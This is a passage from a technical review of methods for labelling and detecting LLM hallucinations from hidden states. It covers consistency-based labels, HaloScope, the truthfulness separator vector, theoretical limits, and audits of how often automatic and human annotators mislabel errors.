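Both networks read the same hidden states, so the difference between the last two columns is the accuracy lost by using confidence instead of the truth. The loss is about 1 point on simple statements and more than 9 on text that models wrote freely. The accuracy figures should also be read with some caution, because IRIS and two supervised classifiers all scored exactly 93.22% on one part of HaluEval2. They may have given the more common answer every time.

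The labels depend heavily on the prompt. When Srey and colleagues added "I think the answer is false" to the request, the model's stated confidence fell to zero for every statement, which left nothing to learn from. A poorly worded prompt had the same effect on most answers to mathematical problems.

IRIS labels whole statements and reads the model's hidden states while the model checks them, so it would need further changes to label tokens in a long answer. Obeso and colleagues asked each Llama model whether a particular sentence it had written contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. The test on long answers was easier than real use in one respect, because it left out sentences that mixed correct and hallucinated details. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

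Models can judge their own output more accurately when they are given the evidence. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, studied models that describe images, where a hallucination is text that doesn't match the image. They split each description into phrases and asked the same model whether each phrase matched the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the resulting labels agreed with an established automatic evaluation tool on 87.4% of 3,407 samples. The precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.89 imply that about 62% of the samples belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would have produced about 62% agreement.

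Zhang and colleagues used the labels to train a separate model that compares phrases with images, not a probe on hidden states. They paired a phrase labelled correct with one labelled hallucinated, and weighted each pair by the product of the model's confidence in the two labels. A pair with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 gets a weight of 0.86, while one with 0.60 and 0.55 gets 0.33. Removing the weights lowered the trained model's precision on a separate test set from 87.8% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging for labels of unfaithfulness, but it may not extend to facts such as a composer's birthplace, which a model checks from memory rather than against an image.

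### Errors that the model repeats every time

Agreement is poor evidence of truth if the model has learned something false. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Such an answer has zero semantic entropy, so a consistency label marks it as correct. The unanimity filter for trivia questions also looks for full agreement, but it uses an answer key, so it labels a repeated error as wrong.

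Tan and colleagues tested detectors on four models and two question sets, separating self-consistent errors from those that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUCs.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors no better than guessing, and often worse, because the model's correct answers varied more than these errors did. Even probes trained on correctness labels detected them less reliably than other errors. A probe trained on consistency labels would be at a further disadvantage, because its training data would label these errors as correct.

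The problem may grow as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Consistency labels would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes similar errors that persist when the prompt is reworded, and argues that they may require fact-checking against outside sources.

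A different model can sometimes reveal these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues combined the original probe with a probe on a second model's hidden states, which raised the AUC on self-consistent errors in Llama-3.1-8B's science answers from 0.79 to 0.87. Comparing a detail with what another model writes at that point could also improve the labels, but it would introduce the second model's mistakes.

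### True details that vary between samples

Consistency labels can also mark true answers as hallucinated when several different answers are correct. Suppose Ellingsen wrote five symphonies and the model has learned all their titles. If it continues the sentence "One of her symphonies is" ten times and names each symphony twice, the entropy is log 5, or 1.61. The entropy for the year she began composing was only 0.90, even though most of those samples were wrong. Any threshold between these values would label a true title as hallucinated and a false year as correct.

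*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds this pattern in measured uncertainty scores. Correct answers to questions with several valid answers have higher uncertainty than other correct answers, and their scores overlap more with those of wrong answers. Ambiguous questions can instead produce low uncertainty scores, because the model may answer consistently under one interpretation even though the question has no single answer.

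Clustering can also split answers that agree. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The first implies the second, but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate clusters. If six samples give the decade and four give the longer period, the entropy is 0.67, although all ten could be true.

A long answer gives the model many choices between true details, such as which of a person's works, colleagues or awards to mention. The questions in LongFact++ ask for as many specific details as possible, so resampling would be especially likely to label true details as hallucinated in the kind of text that long-form probes train on.

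## Learning from unlabelled model output

Resampling multiplies the computation needed for each label. A deployed chatbot already writes a lot of text, some of it false, and computes a hidden state for every token. Several methods try to sort this text into true and false without checking any of it, or after checking only a few dozen answers.

### A pool with an unknown share of errors

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, describe the pool of ordinary answers as a mixture of two distributions:

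P_pool = (1 − π) × P_true + π × P_hal

The distribution of unlabelled answers is modelled as (1 − π)P_true + πP_hal, where P_true is the distribution of true answers, P_hal is the distribution of hallucinated ones, and π is the share of hallucinated answers, which is unknown in advance. With π = 0.3, a pool of 1,000 answers has about 300 hallucinated ones. Statisticians use the same formula for data contaminated by a minority of bad measurements.

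Because the formula doesn't show which answers are hallucinated, Du and colleagues also assume that most answers are true and that the hallucinated minority lie farther from the average hidden state.

### HaloScope step by step

HaloScope turns the assumption into labels and then trains a classifier on them.

1. For each question and answer, store the hidden state f of the last token at one chosen layer.
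2. Subtract the average hidden state of the whole pool from each f. This is called centring.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that finds the directions in which the centred states spread out most. The direction v₁ has the largest spread, v₂ has the largest spread at right angles to v₁, and so on. Each direction has a number σ that measures its spread.
4. Score each answer by how far it lies from the centre along the top k directions: ζ = (1/k) × Σ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²
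5. Label an answer "hallucinated" if ζ is above a threshold T, and "true" otherwise.
6. Train a small neural network on these labels to score new answers.

The invented example below has six answers, each with a hidden state of only two numbers. The average state is (3, 2). After centring, the squares of the first numbers sum to 28 and those of the second numbers to 6, so v₁ is the horizontal direction. For simplicity, the score uses only v₁ and leaves out σ.

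| Answer | In fact | Hidden state | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| B | True | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| C | True | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| D | True | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| E | Hallucinated | (6, 3) | (3, 1) | 9 |
| F | Hallucinated | (6, 1) | (3, −1) | 9 |

A threshold of 6 labels every answer correctly. The full formula with k = 2 gives 11.8 for A and B, 3.9 for C and D, and 25.0 for E and F, so the ranking is the same.

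The score ignores which side of the centre an answer lies on, a weakness the classifier can correct. A new true answer at (−1, 2) would score 16 and look hallucinated. A classifier trained on the six labels would probably classify it as true, because it lies on the same side as A to D. Du and colleagues found that the classifier detected hallucinations better than the score alone on all four of their question sets.

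### How well it works

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; on TriviaQA; and on CoQA and TyDiQA-GP, whose questions are about a supplied passage. The table gives AUCs for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Question set | HaloScope | Best other method | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
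| CoQA | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

HaloScope's lead is large on two datasets and very small on the other two. With OPT-6.7B, another open model, its AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, and it led by 0.01 to 0.09. Du and colleagues labelled every answer in the TruthfulQA pool and trained a classifier on those labels, which had an AUC of 0.81, only 0.02 above HaloScope's.

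These results still depend on some labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 labelled answers per question set to choose the layer, k and T. The unlabelled pool for TruthfulQA had only 512 answers, about five for each labelled one. The choices matter, because adding up the scores from all layers instead of using the best one lowered the AUC on TruthfulQA from 0.79 to 0.66.

The TruthfulQA figures are also unstable. The test set has only about 200 answers, and a different random split of the data gave an AUC of 0.76. Pools of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 answers gave AUCs of 0.73, 0.76, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.76, and adding the last 12 answers apparently raised the AUC to 0.79. A difference of 0.03 on this set may be due to chance.

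HaloScope did much worse in a later test on newer models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering, HaloScope's average AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.61 across four Llama and Qwen models, while a classifier trained on labelled hidden states reached 0.74 to 0.81. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, needs no training and reached 0.67 to 0.76. On seven other kinds of task, such as summaries and computer code, HaloScope scored between 0.51 and 0.70.

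Part of the gap may come from differences in set-up. By default, Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all answer tokens, whereas Du and colleagues used the last token. Du and colleagues counted an answer as true if a program found it similar enough to a stored answer, while Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that grading by word overlap makes detectors look better than they are, and that answer length can detect hallucinations about as well as some complex methods.

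### Why the main direction need not be truth

Singular value decomposition finds whatever varies most in the pool, which may be subject, length, language or style rather than truth. If E and F in the example were true, but were the only two answers about law in a pool otherwise about chemistry, the arithmetic would be the same and HaloScope would label both as hallucinated.

Some experiments support the hope that truth stands out in a model's hidden states. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used contrast pairs, two copies of a question with opposite answers attached, such as "Yes" and "No". Subtracting one copy's hidden state from the other's removes much of what they share, including the subject. The main direction among these differences often separated true answers from false ones. HaloScope doesn't use contrast pairs, so it can't remove the subject's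 influence this way.

Even with contrast pairs, an unsupervised method can find the wrong feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The main direction then separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. It classified the reviews correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

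Real data is unlikely to contain a distraction like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural one. They added a sentence giving the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert on film reviews. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. The same problem could realistically arise in a pool of chatbot answers, because users often state their opinions in their questions.

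The same paper gives a mathematical reason for such failures. Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods it tested, trains a probe without labels by minimising

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the "Yes" and "No" copies. The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should, and the second is smaller when the scores are more confident. Both terms are zero for a probe that sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for the others. This probe has the lowest possible loss, although its scores don't depend on which answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the same loss using any yes-or-no property of the questions. Which property training finds depends on the data, the prompt and the probe's starting values.

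### When the pool changes

HaloScope's assumption that hallucinated answers lie farther from the average depends on those answers being a minority. Adding six more hallucinated answers like E and F to the example makes eight hallucinated answers and four true ones, and moves the average of the first number from 3 to 4.5. The true answers then score 12.25 or 6.25 and the hallucinated ones score 2.25, so with the threshold still at 6, HaloScope labels all twelve answers incorrectly.

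Hallucinated answers are sometimes the majority, as in the SimpleQA test by Obeso and colleagues. Real hidden states do not form two neat clusters, so the reversal would be less complete than in the example. It would show up as an AUC below 0.5 on labelled validation answers, but only if those answers came from the new pool.

A change of subject seems to matter less, at least between similar question sets. Du and colleagues used the directions from TriviaQA answers to label TruthfulQA answers, which lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.76. But they trained the classifier on the TruthfulQA pool, so the test shows only that the directions transfer. They acknowledge that large differences between the pool and the test data reduce HaloScope's accuracy.

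### The truthfulness separator vector

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, use a few labels to change the hidden states so that true and hallucinated answers separate. They take a "truthfulness separator vector", which has as many dimensions as a hidden state, multiply it by 5, and add it to every token's hidden state at one of the earlier layers. The later layers process the altered states as usual, and the last token's state at the final layer, scaled to length 1, represents the answer. They add the vector only when scoring a finished answer, so the text stays the same.

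Training has two stages. The first uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other question sets. Each class has a prototype, a vector that marks the typical position of its answers. If r is the state representing an answer, the chance that the answer is hallucinated is

p = exp(10 × μ_hal · r) / [exp(10 × μ_hal · r) + exp(10 × μ_true · r)]

An answer with a similarity of 0.3 to the hallucinated prototype and 0.1 to the true one gets p = 0.88. Training adjusts the separator vector to raise the probability of the correct label, and moves each prototype towards the average of its class.

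The second stage assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled pool by optimal transport, a method for matching two sets with the least total mismatch. Here it matches answers to classes, favouring labels that agree with the first-stage probabilities while giving each class the same share of the pool as it has among the labelled answers. Suppose 40% of the labelled answers are hallucinated, and the first stage gives ten unlabelled answers hallucination probabilities between 0.05 and 0.45. Optimal transport labels roughly the top four as hallucinated, whereas a cut at 0.5 would label none. Park and colleagues keep the 128 answers whose pseudo-labels agree best with the first-stage probabilities, add them to the labelled ones, and train again.

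The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B, with the contribution of each stage.

| Question set | HaloScope | Vector, labelled answers only | Vector, with unlabelled pool | Vector, whole pool labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open (general questions) | 0.627 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

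The separator vector beat HaloScope by 0.08 to 0.14. Most of that gain came from the few labelled answers, and the unlabelled pool added another 0.03 to 0.05. Without the vector, the prototypes were little better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.54, and adding the unlabelled pool barely changed them. Eight labelled answers were too few, but 32 or 64 worked almost as well as labelling every answer.

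In addition to the 32 labels, Park and colleagues used 100 labelled answers per question set to choose the layer and other settings. The truth labels used to compute the AUCs again come from similarity to a stored answer. When GPT-4o graded the TruthfulQA answers instead, the separator vector's AUC fell to 0.751 and HaloScope's to 0.633.

Choosing only the most confident answers kept the pseudo-labels accurate. On TruthfulQA, 95% of the 128 pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 82% for the largest selection that Park and colleagues tried. Flipping labels until a quarter were wrong lowered the AUC from 0.842 to 0.813.

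The method also works fairly well when the assumed error rate is wrong. When Park and colleagues used equal numbers of true and hallucinated labelled answers, or reversed the proportions found in the pool, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.84 for one trained on TriviaQA itself.

### What theory says about learning without labelled errors

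Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector can succeed in principle. Their setting has a list of possible worlds, one of which is real. Each world makes some statements true and the rest false. The detector sees the real world's true statements one at a time. It can also check whether a given statement is true in any particular world on the list, and whether the language model would produce it. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

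A detector can provably learn to spot hallucinations from unlabelled examples exactly when it could work out from the same examples which possible world is real. Earlier results by E. Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) show that identifying the real world this way is impossible for most collections of possible worlds, so detection is impossible for them too.

For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are true. If the language model produces every statement, it hallucinates in each numbered world but not in the further one.

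An adversary shows the detector statement 1 over and over. World 1 would produce exactly these examples, so a working detector must at some point output "hallucinates". The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, and so on through every statement. Since the detector eventually sees every statement, the real world is the one in which all are true. But the detector outputs "hallucinates" infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer.

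Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a different case, in which world n contains the multiples of n. That case is solvable, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals n. Their mistake doesn't affect the proof.

A second theorem shows that labelled errors remove the difficulty for every collection of worlds. The detector receives every statement, true and false, with a correct label. It checks each statement labelled false and outputs "hallucinates" as soon as it finds one the model would produce. If the model does produce a false statement, that statement appears after a finite time.

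Some of the assumptions favour the detector, since the examples contain no mistakes, every true statement eventually appears, and computing time is unlimited. This makes the impossibility result stronger, but the positive result doesn't show how many labelled errors a real detector needs. The setting also leaves out prompts, and it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not which of its statements are false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some of the labels are wrong.

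Neither theorem covers a mixed pool like HaloScope's, which includes errors but doesn't mark them. In the theorems' setting, a pool of the model's own answers would add nothing, because the detector can already query the model. It still couldn't distinguish two cases that differ only in which statements are true. HaloScope can do better than guessing only because it reads hidden states, which the theory leaves out, and assumes that truth affects them in a particular way. The labelled validation answers test that assumption. The separator vector uses labelled errors directly, which fits the second theorem, although 32 answers are far from a label for every statement.

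### What stands in the way of token labels

HaloScope and the separator vector label whole answers. In a pool of long answers, nearly all would belong to P_hal, leaving almost no truthful answers to separate from the hallucinated ones.

Treating each token as a separate item causes other problems. The last tokens of short answers are fairly comparable because each one follows a complete reply, but hidden states in the middle of a text also depend on the word itself, its grammatical role and the subject of the paragraph. The main directions in these states would probably separate names from prepositions before separating true names from false ones. The mixture model also assumes that items are independent, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

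The share of hallucinated tokens also varies widely, at 6%, 29% and 59% in the three test sets of *External Observers May See More Clearly*. A rule that treats the outlying group as errors could work on the first set and fail on the last.

Limiting the pool to entity spans, and comparing dates only with dates and people only with people, would remove some of the unwanted variation. It would still leave differences such as how famous a person is, which might be hard to separate from truth with this kind of method.

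*HARP* (2025) scores every token by projecting its hidden state onto a chosen set of directions, and uses the highest token score as the answer's score. In its example, the token "Shanghai" scores 0.73 in a sentence that names Shanghai as the capital of the United States, while every token of the correct answer scores below 0.01. This resembles the span-max loss with the whole answer as the span. In a long answer with 15 errors, a high score on one error would be enough to give the whole answer a high score, so training would do little to raise the scores of the other 14.

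*SpanUQ* (2026) tested how well an answer-level score finds individual errors. It gave every span in an answer the same HaloScope score, and the average AUC was 0.82, about 0.11 below that of a detector built for spans. A shared score can separate answers with many errors from answers with few, but it cannot rank two spans in the same answer. Unlike the original, the HaloScope version tested fits a simple classifier to averaged last-layer states from about 17,000 answers.

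*External Observers May See More Clearly* excludes answer-level detectors from its comparison because their scores don't map onto tokens, and trains on marked spans instead.

Park and colleagues suggest two extensions of the separator vector for future work. One is to apply it just before and just after each entity and look for a jump in the score. The other is to break a long answer into short question-answer pairs and score each one. This second method has the same mapping problem as claim-level labels.

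## How often automatic labels are wrong

An annotator can make three kinds of mistake when it marks up a long answer. It can miss a false detail, which then enters training as background with the label 0. It can mark a true detail as hallucinated, which is a false alarm. It can also find a real error but start or end the span in the wrong place. If only the year is wrong in the invented sentence "She grew up in Bergen, began composing in 1931 and studied with Per Dahl", then skipping the year is a miss, marking "Per Dahl" is a false alarm, and marking "began composing in 1931" is a boundary error.

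False alarms and missed errors need separate tests, because rechecking the spans that an annotator returned will find only the false alarms.

### Two audits of the web-search labels

Obeso and colleagues ran two main audits of the labels from their web-search pipeline. In the smaller one, a person searched the web for each of 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's label. The person and Claude agreed on 42 of them (84%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 71% to 92%. Checking about 200 spans would have narrowed it to roughly five points on either side. The 84% figure also doesn't separate Claude's mistakes from the person's, or false alarms from false details that Claude accepted.

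The larger audit used errors planted at recorded positions.

1. Obeso and colleagues took factual passages from Wikipedia articles on a range of topics.
2. A language model rewrote each passage as conversational dialogue without changing the facts, so that Claude could not rely on having memorised the article.
3. A language model planted subtle errors, such as wrong dates, misattributed quotes and wrong numbers, and a record was kept of where each one was.
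4. The usual pipeline annotated the text, and Obeso and colleagues compared its labels with the record.

The 100 texts contained 904 planted errors, about nine each.

| Detail in the text | What the pipeline did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Extracted it and labelled it hallucinated | 729 of 904 (80.6%) |
| Planted error | Extracted it and labelled it "Supported" | 0 of 904 |
| Planted error | Did not extract it | 175 of 904 (19.4%) |
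| Unchanged detail that the pipeline extracted | Labelled it "Supported" | 84.2% |
| Unchanged detail that the pipeline extracted | Labelled it hallucinated | 15.8% |

All 175 misses happened at extraction, and Claude accepted none of the planted errors it had picked out for checking. This test result supports the decision by Prasad and colleagues to give extraction its own stage. The missed errors would enter training as background tokens. Obeso and colleagues don't break the misses down by type. Some may have been in phrases without a name, date or number, and Claude may have copied others inexactly, so that the exact-match check discarded them.

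Obeso and colleagues warn that the results may overstate how well the pipeline works on real answers, because Wikipedia facts are easy to verify. This probably matters most for false alarms, because real answers contain more true details that are hard to confirm.

On the other hand, some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. If a planted error replaces a chemist's name, the unchanged birth year in the next sentence belongs to the wrong person. Claude is instructed to judge each detail in context, so it should flag the year, but that flag would count as a mistake in the audit. With nine errors in each text, this could happen fairly often.

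Obeso and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, re-annotate 224 test answers. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.923 against the new labels and 0.910 against the old ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.941 and 0.933. Changing the annotator made little difference to the probes' scores. This is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because two models from the same company with the same search tool could make the same mistakes.

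### False alarms among the "hallucinated" labels

The effect of a 15.8% false alarm rate depends on how many of the extracted entities are true. Suppose the pipeline extracts 1,000 entities and 25% of them are false. If it performs as it did on the planted errors, it flags all 250 false entities. It also flags 15.8% of the 750 true ones, or about 119. About 32% of the 369 "hallucinated" labels are therefore wrong. This figure is calculated from the audit results, and nobody has measured it directly.

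| Share of extracted entities that are false | Correct "hallucinated" labels per 1,000 entities | False alarms per 1,000 entities | Share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 142 | 59% |
| 25% | 250 | 119 | 32% |
| 40% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| 50% | 500 | 79 | 14% |

The same annotator's "hallucinated" labels are wrong more often when the target model is more accurate, because fewer of the entities are false. When 10% of the entities are false, most of these labels are wrong. Questions that push the model into obscure details raise the share of false entities, which makes the labels both better and cheaper.

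The "Supported" labels would be almost entirely right in all four cases, because the pipeline accepted none of the 729 planted errors it extracted. In the 25% case, about 88% of labels on extracted entities would be correct. That fits the 84% agreement in the human check, given the width of its interval.

The annotator also misses some errors. If the 250 false entities it caught are 80.6% of all the false details in the text, there are about 310 in total and it missed about 60. False alarms would then be about twice as common as misses.

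The audit doesn't separate false alarms labeled "Not Supported" from those labeled "Insufficient Information", because Obeso and colleagues counted both as hallucinated. If most were "Insufficient Information", Prasad and colleagues' stricter definition would remove most of the false alarms. It would also lose some correct flags, since either label counted as catching one of the 729 planted errors.

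### Annotators that already have the evidence

An annotator with a source document in its prompt doesn't have to search, but it can still misread the document. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, mark unfaithful spans in answers from three smaller models. The answers summarized news articles, responded to questions about supplied passages, or described businesses based on a structured record. Bar-Shalom and colleagues then read the first ten test answers for each model and task, a total of 90 answers with 220 flagged spans.

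Most of the flagged spans were judged to be real errors, and clear misses were rare. The most common mistake was flagging correct text. In one answer about a recipe, Qwen flagged the cooking spray, the cheese and the sliced vegetables, all of which the source passage listed. In a description of a restaurant, it flagged "located in Santa Barbara, CA" because the address field was empty, although the record gave the city in another field. These mistakes occurred mostly in the question-answering and business tasks, where answers restate many items from the source. Summaries had fewer of them, and Qwen flagged nothing in 17 of the 30.

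Bar-Shalom and colleagues give no percentage for the false alarms. They also read Qwen's explanations while judging its labels, which may have made them more inclined to agree. They report that all 220 spans matched the text at the recorded position, but the pipeline ensures this by discarding any span it can't find in the answer.

A smaller problem came from the order of Qwen's output. Qwen listed the spans first, then explained them, and sometimes withdrew one in the explanation. For example, it listed "The magazine issued an apology" and then wrote that the source supported the statement. The program read only the list, so it kept the label. A scan of the full test set found 49 likely cases among 2,967 flagged spans (1.7%). *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a format that should reduce this problem, in which the model writes its reason for each span before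 the span.

Chen and colleagues report percentages, but for whole answers rather than spans. The table compares the decisions of their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each benchmark's labels.

| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (errors written on request) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| RAGTruth | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Dolly (100 answers to web questions) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
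| TRIVIA+ | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On TRIVIA+, the judge was 74.9% accurate, and 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful, which implies it wrongly flagged about 29% of all faithful answers. That rate is nearly twice the false alarm rate for single entities in the Wikipedia audit, but a whole answer has more chances for a false alarm than one entity.

Accuracy can be high even when most flags are wrong. On RAGTruth, the judge classified about 81% of the answers correctly, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Its precision, recall and accuracy imply that only about 18% of the test answers contained an error, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 82% of the time.

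On TRIVIA+, the judge also did worse on long sources. Its F1 was 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters, 0.72 for those between 1,000 and 5,000, and 0.62 for longer ones.

The wording of the prompt can change the labels as much as the choice of dataset does. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) tried five prompts asking GPT-4o whether answers to questions about supplied passages contained a hallucination. Average accuracy was 81% on the CoQA question set and 85% on SQuAD. On CoQA, accuracy ranged from 74% to 86% depending on the prompt. These figures are probably too high for labelling in general. Three people had labelled about 100 answers from each set, and the comparison kept only the answers on which all three agreed, which left out the hardest cases.

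### Errors in reasoning

Automatic annotators seem to make different mistakes on mathematics. Min, Pang and colleagues scored each of TokenHD's four critics against the combined labels from GPT-5 and o3.

| Critic | Token-level F1 on solutions with errors, four test sets |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35 to 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 to 56 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 68 to 76 |

Every critic left at least 97% of the tokens unmarked in solutions without errors. False alarms were probably this rare because a critic can confirm a calculation without outside evidence. Most of the disagreement was about which tokens to mark in wrong solutions.

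The reference labels are imperfect too. GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 84 to 88 against the combined labels, and o3 had 79 to 86, although each had contributed half of them. Min, Pang and colleagues asked people to rate the combined labels from 1 to 5, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratings averaged 4.63 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. For mathematics and science, the raters gave 4.69 for whether the marked spans contained errors and 4.57 for whether the labels covered the main errors.

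These ratings are encouraging, but they can't be converted into an error rate. The raters' assistant was also a language model, so it could make the same mistakes as GPT-5 and o3. The ratings apply only to the evaluation labels, not to the critics' labels used for training.

### Where a span begins and ends

None of the percentages for the web-search labels measures whether the labeled spans start and end in the right place. The planted-error audit seems to count any returned span that overlaps the error as a success, so marking a 13-token phrase that contains a wrong year would count as fully correct.

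Researchers who study span annotation usually measure overlap in characters. Precision is the share of the annotator's span that lies inside the reference span, recall is the share of the reference span that the annotator covers, and F1 combines the two. Suppose a person marks "2002", which serves as the reference, and a model marks "born in 2002". Four of the model's 12 characters overlap the reference, so precision is 0.33. Recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5, although both annotators found the same error.

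Human annotators also score low on this measure when compared with each other. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), a study of translation errors, the F1 between human annotators was at most 0.51, and agreement between models and people was mostly lower. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared annotations of short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer texts. The F1 was 0.28 to 0.34 between two groups of people, and 0.16 to 0.29 between the people and two models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3.

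Such scores combine disagreement about where an error starts and ends with disagreement about whether there is an error at all. Comparing the number of marked spans helps separate the two. For the hotels with longer source texts, the two groups of people marked 176 and 154 spans, while GPT-4o marked 258 and Gemma 3 marked 85. Disagreement about boundaries can't explain gaps that large. The model o3-mini marked very few spans, but those were accurate. The choice of annotator can therefore determine whether the labels contain mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

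Instructions meant to correct an annotator's tendency may have the opposite effect. When Schmidtová and colleagues asked the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct description, the models marked more errors. But detailed guidelines seem to help. Kasner and colleagues tested annotators on short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts, and scored them with an F1 that counts a match only if the error category is also right. Removing the extended guidelines lowered the F1 of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.20 to 0.11 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.25 to 0.20.

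### How accurate people are

Human labels are the usual standard for judging automatic ones, but people also make many mistakes. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, with feedback on systematic errors. By the end of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long source texts made the work unusually hard.

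With two possible labels, two annotators who made unrelated mistakes and were each right 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of the items, and 92% of those shared labels would be correct. The actual figure of 89% is lower, which suggests that people tend to be wrong about the same items. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence in the first part of the dataset. For the rest, they removed the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sentence.

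The judge's 74.9% on the same benchmark is just below the score of one trained person, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The people labelled sentences, while the judge labelled whole answers, which combine the labels of several sentences. In a closer comparison, Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between language models and people, but the models had an error rate similar to that of skilled crowdworkers.

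Unskilled annotation can be much worse. Only 24% of the crowdworkers in the hotel study passed both attention checks, although the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing. Experts then reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32 of them (53%). That share of false alarms is higher than the 32% calculated above for the web-search labels, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention checks.

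Human error also affects what the 84% agreement with Claude means. If the person who checked the 50 spans was right 90% of the time, and that person's mistakes were unrelated to Claude's, Claude would have to be right about 92% of the time to produce that agreement. But their mistakes are probably related, because both searched the same web and could reject a true detail that no page mentions or accept a false one that many pages repeat. Such shared errors count as agreement, so they could make the 84% overstate Claude's accuracy.

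### What the audits leave out

None of these audits measures what share of a model's own errors a search-based annotator finds in long answers. The 80.6% recall is for planted errors, which were mostly precise changes of the kind the prompt tells Claude to look for. A model's own errors also include false connections between real people and events, which are harder to extract as a single entity, so recall on them could be lower. Bar-Shalom and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They found few clear misses, but they did not count them, and their annotator had the source text.

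There is also no figure for how the rate of false alarms varies with the obscurity of the subject. A test on Wikipedia facts can't provide one, because all of those facts are documented. The annotators in these audits are mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but how many fewer would have to be measured separately.

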